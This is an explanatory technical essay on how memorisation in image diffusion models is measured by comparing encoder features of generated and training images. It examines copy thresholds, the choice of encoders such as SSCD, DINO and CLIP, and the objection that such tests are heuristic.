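# Measuring memorisation in diffusion models by comparing encoder features

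## What is being measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed process that gradually turns training pictures into noise and a learned process that turns noise back into pictures. Training teaches the network to estimate the clean picture behind a noisy one. Generation starts from pure noise, which the network removes step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written prompts, is a well-known example.

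Memorisation is a diffusion model's retention of a particular training image. The most direct sign of it is a copy, a generated image that reproduces all or part of the training image. Researchers usually look for copies with a second neural network, an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers. If the list for a generated image is close enough to the list for some training image, they call the generated image a copy. The model's copying rate is the share of its generated images that count as copies under this test.

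Privacy motivated almost all the early research, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) note in *The Files are in the Computer*. Even the fact that a medical dataset included someone's scan can be sensitive. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, add the case of a person who has asked a company to delete their data and wants to know whether the model still reflects it. Lawsuits then made copyright a concern too. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a "copy" of that work under US copyright law, though courts and scholars disagree about this. Measuring memorisation also helps researchers find out whether a model can make new pictures. Picture quality alone doesn't show this, since a model that only reproduced its training set would produce excellent pictures too.

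### Why a perfect fit would only copy

The training objective itself favours copying. In a notation close to that of Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training images, each written out as a long list of pixel values. Let $z$ be random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ the noise level. The network, or denoiser, $m$ receives a noisy image and returns its guess at the clean one. At noise level $\sigma$, training tries to make this loss small:

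$$L_\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_z\,\lVert m(x_i+\sigma z)-x_i\rVert^2$$

This is the average squared error of the guess, and the full loss averages it over many noise levels.

Now suppose that $m$ could be any function at all. One can then pick the best guess separately for each noisy image $y$. Training image $x_i$ produces $y$ with a probability density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the best guess minimises the squared distances to the training images, each weighted by that density. A weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the weighted mean:

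$$m^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The weights form a softmax, so they are positive and add up to one, and they are largest for the training images nearest to $y$. Do and Alabi carry out the same minimisation for a network that predicts the noise instead of the clean image.

For example, suppose the training set is two one-pixel images with values 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel has value 4. At $\sigma=10$ the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48, and the best guess is a blend, 4.75. At $\sigma=1$ the first weight exceeds 0.9999 and the guess is practically 0. Generation runs from high noise to low, and each step moves the picture towards the current guess. As the noise vanishes, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image, so the picture ends up at that image. *On the Edge of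 Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that with enough capacity and perfect optimisation, every image the model generates is exactly a training image.

Real networks stop short of this minimum, and Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, attribute to that shortfall any ability to generate something new. The shortfall depends heavily on the amount of data. Dodson and colleagues compared a model trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with one trained on all 50,000. They counted a generated image as a copy when its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In a test using 256 images, 92.2% of the first model's images were copies by that rule, and none of the second's were. Pham (2026), in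 *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that copying also declined as the training set grew on four image collections. On the two where Pham varied the size of the network, bigger networks kept copying up to larger training sets.

Even the model that copied 92.2% of the time differed noticeably from the exact minimiser. Dodson and colleagues gave both unseen photographs with very little noise added. The minimiser turned nearly every photograph into a training image, while the trained model did so with almost none. The trained model's copying came from medium noise levels. When they substituted the other model's denoiser at those levels only, the copies disappeared.

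The training loss can't replace a test for memorisation either. In a simplified mathematical model of wide networks, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that the loss can vanish without the model generating training images. The network fits the noisy training data through narrow bumps around each example, and the generation process never passes through them. The network doesn't generalise well either, because by then it has lost the structure of the data. Measuring how often a real model copies therefore requires examining the images it generates.

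### Comparing images through an encoder

Comparing images pixel by pixel can miss copies, because a shift of a few pixels or a change in brightness can alter most of the values in a picture that a viewer would call the same. An encoder is supposed to be less sensitive to such changes. It turns an image into a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, called features (also an embedding or descriptor). The usual encoder in this field is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which was trained to recognise edited copies.

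Three entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that a generated image has the features $(1, 2, 2)$ and a training image has $(2, 2, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths:

$$\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot2+2\cdot1}{3\cdot3}=\frac{8}{9}\approx0.89$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths don't affect it, so a training image with features $(4, 4, 2)$ would also score 0.89. If the only other training image has features $(2, -2, 1)$, its inner product with the generated image is $2-4+2=0$. The first training image is therefore the nearest neighbour, and the test compares its score of 0.89 with a threshold. The test reports a copy if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.95.

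Many programs first scale every feature vector to length 1. The inner product then equals the cosine similarity, and the squared distance between two vectors equals two minus twice the similarity, so all three measures pick the same nearest neighbour.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, ran this kind of search on Stable Diffusion. They generated images from 9,000 captions in its training data and looked for each image's nearest neighbour among 12 million training images. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.5. The 12 million images were the reference set, which is the part of the training data that a test searches. The model was trained on more than two billion images. It could also reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the reference set, so the search could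 not find that match.

### Kinds of copying

We can't tell from a similarity of 0.89 what the two images have in common. In pixel-level copying, they match almost pixel for pixel. The standard example is a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. When prompted with only her name, Stable Diffusion produces the photograph from its training set. The output is a little grainier and slightly shifted, but Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that it is plainly the same picture.

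Reconstructive copying reproduces the objects or the scene without matching the pixels. The term comes from Somepalli and colleagues' phrase "reconstructive memory". For example, in one of their experiments they started with a prompt for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* and removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. The wave in every image still resembled Hokusai's in structure.

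Partial copying reproduces only part of a training image, such as its background or layout. When Somepalli and colleagues included the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" in a prompt, about a fifth of the generated images contained the same sofa from the training data.

The first two kinds differ in how closely the copy matches the original. Partial copying is about how much of the image is copied, so a partial copy can also be a pixel-level one within its region. Terms vary between papers. *TACO* (2026), on locating copied regions, uses "global" memorisation for copying of the whole image and "local" memorisation for copying confined to part of it. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025) further divides partial copies into foreground and background, on the ground that copying a background colour scheme does much less harm than copying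 a copyrighted object.

A generated image can have recognisable content without being a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann show generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is easy to recognise, and the pictures may well raise copyright questions, but no training image shows that scene; the model combined things it had learned separately.

### Emission, retention and membership

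Comparing generated images with training images can show that a model produces copies. It does not show whether the model stores an image it has not produced, or whether a given image was in the training set, although people often read both into the result.

How much training data a model reproduces depends on how one prompts it and what one counts. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes the best-known attempt to extract training images, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2023. Carlini's team took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, generated 500 images from each and searched the resulting 175 million for groups of near-identical images. They confirmed 94 training images under a strict pixel criterion and 109 by eye. They used the same version of Stable Diffusion for which Somepalli and colleagues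 reported 1.88%. The two results are hard to compare because Carlini's team counted distinct training images, while Somepalli's team measured a share of generated images under a much looser test.

Retention is the broader concept. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has memorised an image if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy from the model by any means, including prompting. An emitted copy therefore proves retention, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't retained the image. They compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans of the books, including the one page in ten that Google permanently withholds from search previews.

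Sharma and Martiniani offer some evidence that diffusion models hold images in this way. They added noise to an image, had Stable Diffusion remove it without any prompt, and repeated the cycle 10,000 times. In one run the model settled on a room with a yellow chair and kept returning to it for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-duplicates of the room on the web. Earlier work had already listed the room among the scenes that Stable Diffusion copies most, but the experiment shows that repeated cycling can bring up stored images that, according to Sharma and Martiniani, ordinary sampling rarely reaches. A model can therefore retain a good deal even if it copies nothing on a particular set of prompts.

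Membership is a weaker criterion than either. Do and Alabi define it through a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training image or a fresh image from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of image it was. The model doesn't have to produce a copy, because the attacker can exploit its tendency to denoise training images more accurately than others. On CIFAR-10, their method identified 50.8% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the fresh ones. Carlini's team generated about a million images from 16 CIFAR-10 models and recovered 1,280 of the 50,000 training images, or 2.6%. The models differed, so the comparison is rough, but on this dataset it was far easier to detect membership than to extract training images.

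Stable Diffusion complicates that ordering. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) reports that its membership attack did noticeably worse on Stable Diffusion than on small models, even though the training images and the unseen ones came from different collections, which ought to have made them easier to tell apart. Yet Stable Diffusion emits copies, and the closest ones tend to come from images that occur many times in its training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that these source images had 34 duplicates on average, against about 12 for a typical training image. A membership attack's poor average score on randomly drawn training images therefore doesn't show whether the model copies a few heavily repeated ones outright.

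## Defining a copy, and what the definition leaves to the encoder

Almost every feature-based test has the same form. Let $f$ be the encoder, $R$ the reference set, $s$ the measure of similarity and $\tau$ the threshold. A generated image $x$ counts as a copy if

$$\max_{y\in R}\, s\big(f(x),f(y)\big)\ge\tau$$

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the SSCD features of generated images with those of the full training set, using cosine similarity and a threshold of 0.6 to identify copies. They generated 10,000 images per model and reported the share that were not copies as the generalization score. The book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the same test.

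The formula defines a copy only once someone has chosen the encoder, the similarity measure, the reference set and the threshold, and researchers choose differently. A generated image whose best match scores 0.65 under SSCD is a copy for Zhang and colleagues, but not under the threshold of 0.7 in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025). Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, would exclude it from their data, because they use only images that score above 0.9 (labelled memorised) or below 0.5 (labelled new). *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) uses the same two cut-offs. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats scores around 0.5 as a sign that memorisation is unlikely, although Somepalli and colleagues saw a significant amount of copying above that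 level.

The reference set can matter just as much. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* compares each generated image only with the training image paired with its prompt. This is reasonable because the prompts come from a list already known to bring out memorised images, but it could fail badly with captions drawn at random. In the close matches that Somepalli and colleagues examined, every generated image copied a training image other than the one its caption came from, so a comparison with only the paired image would have missed the copying.

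The similarity measure is the choice people notice least. Suppose a generated image contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another. We want the test to match it to both. But ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the generated image lies within 0.3 of each photograph, the photographs must lie within 0.6 of each other. For features of length 1, their cosine similarity would then have to be at least 0.82, even if the two photographs share nothing. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also tried a "split-product", which cuts each feature vector into chunks, compares the corresponding chunks and keeps the highest result, so the car and the tree can match through different chunks.

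Changing the encoder changes which image is nearest. For one picture from Stable Diffusion, Somepalli and colleagues found that the ten best matches under SSCD were all duplicates of one training image, and their edges lined up with those in the generated picture. DINO, a general-purpose encoder trained without labels, returned a more varied set of pictures with similar content.

### The objection

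Buchanan and colleagues argue that a test of this kind replaces the question of what memorisation is with another difficult question, that of how the chosen encoder's features relate to the input images. They grant that such tests seem to work reasonably well in some practical cases, but they call them "ultimately heuristic" and think them unsuitable for building a scientific understanding of diffusion models.

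They make the point in a few sentences before moving on to their own theory. The objection needs a fuller explanation because it is stronger against some uses of these tests than against others.

### What a feature match guarantees about the pixels

Suppose we knew how far the encoder could stretch or shrink distances. Say that for all images $x$ and $y$,

$$a\,\lVert x-y\rVert\le\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le b\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

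with $0<a\le b$. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives this as the definition of a bi-Lipschitz map. Now let the test report a copy when the feature distance is at most $r$. The left-hand inequality guarantees that every reported pair is within pixel distance $r/a$. The right-hand one guarantees that the test catches every pair within pixel distance $r/b$.

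With $a=0.5$, $b=2$ and $r=1$, every pair within a pixel distance of 0.5 is reported, and no pair more than 2 apart is. Between 0.5 and 2, whether a pair is reported depends on the encoder. The upper limit of this range is $b/a$ times the lower one, so if $a=b$ the range disappears and the feature test is just a pixel test in other units. Cosine thresholds fit the same scheme once the features have length 1, with a similarity of 0.5 corresponding to $r=1$ and 0.9 to $r\approx0.45$.

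However, $a$ is zero for the encoders that people use. If an encoder gives an image and its mirror image the same features, the feature distance is zero but the pixel distance is not, so the inequality holds only if $a=0$. The bound $r/a$ is then undefined, and a match no longer limits how much the pixels can differ.

A toy case shows what this can do. Take images made of a single row of four pixels, and an encoder that returns their average brightness:

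| Image | Pixels | Feature | Pixel distance from the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Plain grey | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 10 |

Here $b=0.5$ and $a=0$. With $r=1$ the test is sure to catch every pair within a pixel distance of 2. It also catches the shifted stripes, which is what we wanted from an encoder. But it reports the plain grey image as a copy of the stripes too, and no threshold can prevent this, because all three images have the same features.

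An encoder can give nearly the same features to two images that are far apart in pixels, even if nobody trained it to disregard anything. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) describes how to construct such pairs and proves that a network which reduces the number of dimensions can't be bi-Lipschitz. This applies to any encoder that turns many thousands of pixel values into a few hundred numbers.

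The definition covers every possible array of pixels, most of which look like static, so a lower bound might still hold among the images that a model would plausibly generate. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) points out that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension, but someone would have to show this for the encoder in question. Without a lower bound, images that differ in meaningful ways could have the same features, a problem called "feature collapse".

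### When a whole class shares its features

Buchanan and colleagues cite a well-known example of collapse to show how hard the relation between images and features is. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network to classify images from seven standard datasets, and continued well past the point where the networks made almost no errors on the training images. As training went on, the features of all training images in a class converged on the class average, and the class averages spread out until every pair formed the same angle.

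Suppose the encoder were such a classifier, and the collapse were complete and extended to new images. A generated cat that the classifier recognised as a cat would then have exactly the same features as every cat in the training set. Its best similarity would be 1, so it would count as a copy at any threshold. The copying rate would be 100% for a model that generated new cats without memorising any training images, and also for a set of new cat photographs.

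Moving the threshold wouldn't help. With ten classes, and after subtracting the overall average from the features, the cosine similarity between two images is 1 if they belong to the same class and $-1/9$ if they don't. Every threshold between these values gives the same result, so the test detects only whether two images share a class.

Real encoders do not collapse classes this completely. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread of features within each class relative to the spread between classes. This ratio often shrank towards zero on training images, as Papyan and colleagues had reported, but it stayed well above zero on unseen images in every combination of network and dataset they tried. A generated image is new to the encoder, so the result for unseen images is the relevant one. *Representations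 and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* also concludes that the features of real networks are not consistent with full collapse.

However, a milder version of the problem remains. Hui and colleagues describe a classifier trained only to separate animals from objects, using photographs of five kinds of each. If its features fully collapsed for new images, they could not be used to identify the right kind more than 20% of the time, since all five kinds in each group would look the same. In experiments close to this example, they took networks at different stages of such coarse training and retrained them to make the finer distinctions. The more the features had collapsed on the training images, the worse the retrained networks performed. A copy test needs much finer distinctions still, because it has to separate one photograph of a horse from another.

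SSCD was built to resist collapse. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) added a training term that pushes the features of different images apart. In a preliminary experiment, increasing the weight of this term made the features less useful for classifying images and more useful for finding copies. The extreme case is therefore not evidence against SSCD in particular, but it does show that the general formula can't serve as a definition by itself, because some encoders make it absurd.

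### Pixels are a representation too

One reply to Buchanan and colleagues is that nobody can avoid choosing a representation. Comparing raw pixels amounts to using the encoder $f(x)=x$, for which $a=b=1$. Both guarantees then hold exactly, but only for pixel distance, which gets the order wrong in the toy example. The shifted stripes are 20 away from the original and the plain grey image is only 10, so a pixel test loose enough to catch the shifted copy would also catch the grey image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* makes a similar point about real images. In a space with so many dimensions, the distances between images that don't match pixel for pixel tend to cluster around one value, and then they are little help in telling which images are related.

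I think this shows that pixel distance has no special status, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because we know what pixel distance measures and don't know what distance between a deep encoder's features measures. Buchanan and colleagues themselves use pixel distance, with the same one-third rule as Dodson and colleagues, and they admit that quantifying memorisation is complicated. Their choice is easier to defend for the synthetic data in their experiments than it would be for photographs.

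Pizzi and colleagues built SSCD for a narrower task than the book suggests. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional image, and they distinguish this from recognising the same object from another viewpoint. The book presents SSCD as a remedy for the copying that pixel distance misses, such as a copyrighted cartoon character in a new position. But a new drawing of a known character doesn't meet Pizzi and colleagues' definition of a copy, so a low SSCD score doesn't rule out that the model has reused the character.

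### Which changes should not count

A better reply is that we want $a$ to be zero for this purpose. Someone who mirrors a photograph or shifts its colours has still copied it, and if pixel distance is the wrong measure of copying, losing a guarantee about it matters little.

The stretching argument can be adapted to this. Let $G$ be the set of edits that we have decided not to count, including no edit at all, and define

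$$d_G(x,y)=\min_{g\in G}\lVert g(x)-y\rVert$$

The distance $d_G(x,y)$ is the pixel distance that remains after the edit in $G$ that brings $x$ and $y$ closest. We now want the encoder to satisfy $a\,d_G(x,y)\le\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert$ for some $a>0$. A match, meaning features at most $r$ apart, would then guarantee that some allowed edit brings the two images within $r/a$ of each other. If $G$ contains sideways shifts that wrap around the edge, the distance from the stripes to the shifted stripes drops to 0, while the distance to plain grey stays at 10. Average brightness still fails as an encoder because it discards more than the shifts, giving stripes and grey the same feature.

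So a tester has to decide which edits belong in $G$, and then check whether the encoder's features stay the same under those edits and no others. Somepalli and colleagues make the first decision informally. They say a generated image replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or the background, "that appears identically in a training image", disregarding minor differences that data augmentation (routine alterations to training images, such as flips and crops) could produce. They chose objects because intellectual property disputes are likely to be about them. They left out similarity of style, which they consider highly subjective and not usually an infringement.

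The edits used to train SSCD are more explicit: flips, crops, colour changes, conversion to grey, blur, rotation, added text and emoji, and JPEG compression. Some versions were also trained on images that combine two pictures. These edits overlap a good deal with what Somepalli and colleagues had in mind, but Pizzi and colleagues define a copy by its origin. An uploaded photograph either derives from a given original or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. Somepalli and colleagues have to define a copy by its appearance, because a diffusion model doesn't produce images by editing a file.

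Defining a copy by appearance requires judgement. Somepalli and colleagues say the similarity required is "subjective" and may depend on the observer and on how varied the images of that kind are. For example, they tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The generated images closest to the training data were of theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas, and their similarity scores stayed below 0.65. Any two photographs of a theatre curtain look rather alike. After looking through the closest pairs, the researchers judged them very similar but not copies. For Stable Diffusion, where the pairs scoring above 0.5 did include clear copies, they declined to fix a definition and showed readers the pairs along with their scores.

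The right set of edits also depends on the purpose of the test. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that training with strong blur makes SSCD less sensitive to fine detail, which helps with the noisy, recompressed copies that circulate online. This might be a drawback for medical scans, because scans of two patients can share their overall shape and differ mainly in detail. An encoder of this kind might give them similar features, so that one is wrongly identified as a copy of the other.

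### Testing an encoder without understanding it

The remaining reply is that we can check an encoder on known copies without understanding its features. This works only if "copy" is defined independently of the score. If a researcher defines a copy as an image with an SSCD similarity above 0.6, the test can't be wrong, so success on known copies is no evidence for it. I don't see an answer to Buchanan and colleagues' objection to that use of the formula. If the researcher first says what a copy is, even loosely, and then treats the score as evidence of one, we can measure the test's error rate.

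Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on DISC2021, a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies. Somepalli and colleagues built their own test sets to fit their definition. For one, they kept a triangular half of a photograph and had a diffusion model fill in the rest. For another, they cut out an object or a background, altered it with flips, blur and colour changes, and pasted it into an unrelated picture. They scored each encoder on how highly it ranked the true source, with 100 as a perfect score. SSCD scored 99.91 on the half-photographs and 67.04 on the pasted regions, which was still the best of the ten encoders they tried. The image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, scored 20.37.

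A tester can use these numbers even if no one can explain them. They indicate that SSCD is reliable when half the picture survives and much less so for a single altered object, which is the case closest to Somepalli and colleagues' own definition. But the scores measure only ranking, and an encoder can rank the true source first and still give it a similarity below the threshold. Pizzi and colleagues also say that a fixed threshold is a harder requirement than a good order of results.

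A check also tests an encoder only on the kinds of pairs it includes. An encoder that sorts the pixel values of the four-pixel images maps both stripes and shifted stripes to $(0, 0, 10, 10)$ and leaves plain grey at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, so it passes the check that average brightness failed. But it also maps an image with a dark left half and a bright right half to $(0, 0, 10, 10)$, even though no shift turns the stripes into that image. The check would reveal this error only if it included such an image.

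The known copies often resemble the encoder's training material. Pizzi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for DISC2021, which was made partly with automatic edits like those SSCD learned from. They answer that the benchmark's exact edits are not known, and that their method also did well when they added only strong blur to a standard set of edits.

When two encoders give the same result, it is less likely to be an accident of one of them. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) compares methods for reducing memorisation using both SSCD and DINO, and the conclusions agree. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that either encoder gives the right copying rate, because both could miss the same copies.

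Known copies made by diffusion models would be the best images for validating an encoder, but few are available. Researchers rely on a list of 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Di and colleagues reported in 2025 that no datasets of memorised images existed for newer models. Anyone testing a newer model can validate the encoder on edited photographs or on the older model's copies, but then has to assume that the newer model copies in much the same way.

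## Choosing the encoder

An encoder's training determines which changes to an image affect its features. SSCD is the usual choice for testing diffusion models, but Pizzi and colleagues designed it for content moderation, to recognise images that moderators have already judged when someone uploads them again with a new crop or an added caption. SSCD supplies a shortlist of likely matches, each of which often needs a slower check. A memorisation test that only compares a score with a threshold lacks this second check.

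### How SSCD works

SSCD builds on SimCLR, an earlier method for learning features from unlabelled images. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images (normally 4,096) and makes two randomly altered versions of each. A convolutional network turns every version into a feature vector $z_i$ of length 1. Let $s_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j/T$, where $T$ is a constant called the temperature. If versions $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, their contrastive loss is

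$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

The loss is small when version $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to any other image in the batch. SSCD uses $T=0.05$, so raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its term in the sum by $e^2\approx7.4$. The loss therefore depends mostly on the partner and the few other images most similar to version $i$.

This loss rewards the right order within each row of comparisons, but a copy test also needs one threshold for all images. Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy and 0.8 to the nearest unrelated image, while another has 0.5 and 0.2. Each copy ranks above the unrelated image, but any threshold low enough to accept the copy at 0.5 also accepts the unrelated image at 0.8.

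Pizzi and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, which spreads the features out:

$$L_{\text{ent}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

The minimum is taken only over versions of other images, so the term never pushes an image away from its own copy. The slope of $-\log d$ is $-1/d$, so the push is ten times as strong at a distance of 0.1 as at a distance of 1. The term therefore moves close neighbours apart while hardly affecting distant ones. The full loss is $L=L_{\text{con}}+\lambda L_{\text{ent}}$, where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the average of the $\ell_{ij}$ and the weight $\lambda$ is normally 30.

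The network, a ResNet-50, produces 2,048 grids of numbers for each image, and each grid shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. Pooling reduces every grid to a single number. SSCD takes the cube root of the average cube:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}a_u^3\right)^{1/3}$$

For a grid with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, this gives about 2.5, while a grid of four 1s gives 1. An ordinary average would give 1 for both. Cubing the values therefore preserves some trace of a pattern that is strong in only one place. A linear layer then projects the 2,048 numbers to 512.

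The last step, whitening, rotates and rescales the features so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance over a large set of background images. Otherwise a few directions in which images vary a lot could dominate the cosine similarity. Pizzi and colleagues compute the whitening from the DISC2021 training images and then scale each vector back to length 1.

SSCD has several public versions. Somepalli and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet. *MONET* (2026), a dataset of captioned images, used one trained on DISC2021 to remove duplicates. A similarity of 0.5 under one version may not be equivalent to 0.5 under the other, so anyone who reports a copying rate should name the version and say whether they applied whitening.

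### Results on DISC2021

The DISC2021 benchmark contains edited copies made by people and by programs. It also has a separate training set of one million images, with no copies among them.

The measure is micro average precision, which ranks the proposed matches for all queries in one list by score. For each true copy in the list, it takes the fraction of entries up to and including that copy that are correct. It then averages these fractions over all true copies, counting zero for any missing from the list. If there are three copies and the list contains a right match, a wrong one and a right one, in that order, the result is $(1+\tfrac23+0)/3\approx0.56$. Because all queries share one list, an encoder does worse if its scores are higher for some kinds of image than for others.

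Pizzi and colleagues measured scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, of 13.1 for SimCLR, 32.2 for DINO and 61.5 for SSCD trained on the DISC2021 training images. SSCD trained on ImageNet with the same edits scored 56.8, so training on the benchmark's kind of image added about five points.

The entropy term mattered more. With a simpler set of edits, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 30 took the score from 33.0 to 50.4. The same change makes an encoder worse at classification, which doesn't matter for a copy test. But with $\lambda$ above 40, training became unstable, and the features tended to spread out evenly without keeping copies together.

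Even the ImageNet version of SSCD ranked the true source first for only about 78% of the copies, compared with 39% for SimCLR. SimCLR often matched blurry pictures with other blurry pictures, and grainy ones with other grainy ones. This error would matter in a memorisation test because a weak generator may give all its images the same blur.

Pizzi and colleagues also tried correcting each score for how ordinary the query is, by subtracting the query's average similarity to its three nearest neighbours in a background set of unrelated images. A match at 0.7 drops to 0.1 if this average is 0.6, while a match at 0.6 drops only to 0.5 if the average is 0.1. The correction raised SSCD's result from 61.5 to 72.5, but it can hide genuine copies of images that resemble the background set.

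### What other encoders represent

The other common encoders have different training goals. Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, so it can ignore details that don't help distinguish them. CLIP learned from captions, which seldom mention texture or exact position. DINO learned to match its output for one view of an image to a slowly updated copy's output for another view. DINOv2 applies a similar method to a larger and more varied collection of images. None of these goals requires an encoder to separate two photographs of the same subject.

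*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) uses heat maps to show which parts of an image most affected a score that compares generated images with real ones, using a different encoder each time. With Inception, these parts were often outside the face in a portrait, and in a bedroom they were a single object. With CLIP, they were a few main objects, such as the bed or a person's eyes and lips. With DINOv2, they included the structure of the whole image as well as the main objects.

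Stein and colleagues also examined MAE and data2vec, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. These encoders' features captured lower-level detail, such as textures and shapes across the whole image, and grouped images less by kind of object. CLIP's features grouped images by kind of object the most, which helps explain why a CLIP search finds other pictures of the same thing, while an SSCD search finds copies of the picture itself. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, but for judging whether generated images look realistic, not for finding copies.

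### Altered copies and similar subjects

Somepalli and colleagues compared ten encoders on ten datasets before testing any diffusion models. Five datasets contained artificial copies. These included the half-photographs and pasted objects already described, square patches pasted into other photographs, and pictures in which a diffusion model had painted the 80% surrounding a patch. The other five were existing collections for finding different photographs of the same or similar subjects, such as landmarks, products or bird species.

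On average rank, three encoders almost tied. DINO with the split-product and Swin, a network trained to classify ImageNet, both had 4.1, and SSCD had 4.2. But that average combines two opposite results. Ranking the ten encoders separately within each group, from the published scores, gives this:

| Encoder | Average rank, artificial copies | Average rank, similar subjects | Average rank, all ten |
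|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 1.2 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| DINO with split-product | 1.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 6.8 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| CLIP | 9.0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

SSCD was nearly perfect on the half-photographs but scored only 2.00 out of 100 on the bird species, the lowest of the ten encoders. That low score is acceptable in a copy test, because two photographs of different sparrows are not copies and an encoder that placed them together would be harder to use. Swin had the best score on the birds, 15.49, but the worst on the half-photographs, 40.74. The half-photograph scores are the better guide for a tester looking for altered copies, while the bird scores are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model reproduces a landmark from new angles.

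DINO did well on copies partly because Somepalli and colleagues compared its features using the split-product, which they chose to deal with composites, such as the picture with a car from one photograph and a tree from another. Ordinary cosine similarity does worse the more sources a composite has. Suppose the features of $m$ source photographs are all at right angles. The squares of their cosine similarities to any one image then sum to at most 1. A composite that resembles all of them equally can therefore reach at most $1/\sqrt m$ with each, which is 0.71 for two sources, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A threshold of 0.6 would miss an even mixture of three such photographs, although every part of it came from the training data.

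With $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the chunks of a feature vector, the split-product is

$$s_{\text{split}}(x,y)=\max_{k}\; f_k(x)\cdot f_k(y)$$

DINO's network divides an image into a grid of small patches and produces a vector for each, so those vectors serve as the chunks. Two photographs with nothing in common can then both match the composite and still score near zero against each other.

The split-product compares each chunk only with the corresponding chunk, so it may fail to match an object that has moved. Because one good chunk is enough, it might also match two pictures on a patch of plain sky. On the dataset where objects had moved and changed size, DINO with the split-product scored 46.42 and SSCD scored 67.04. On the pasted squares, DINO did slightly better, with 93.53 against 89.78. The two encoders differ in too many ways to attribute either gap to the split-product alone, but the results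 give no reason to assume that it handles every composite.

### Images unlike the encoder's training data

All these comparisons used ordinary photographs. *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham et al., 2025) warns that SSCD should probably be used only with datasets that resemble its training data, such as ImageNet or LAION, the web images used to train Stable Diffusion. The warning is based on the trouble earlier researchers had in moving feature-based tests from Stable Diffusion to other datasets, not on a new experiment.

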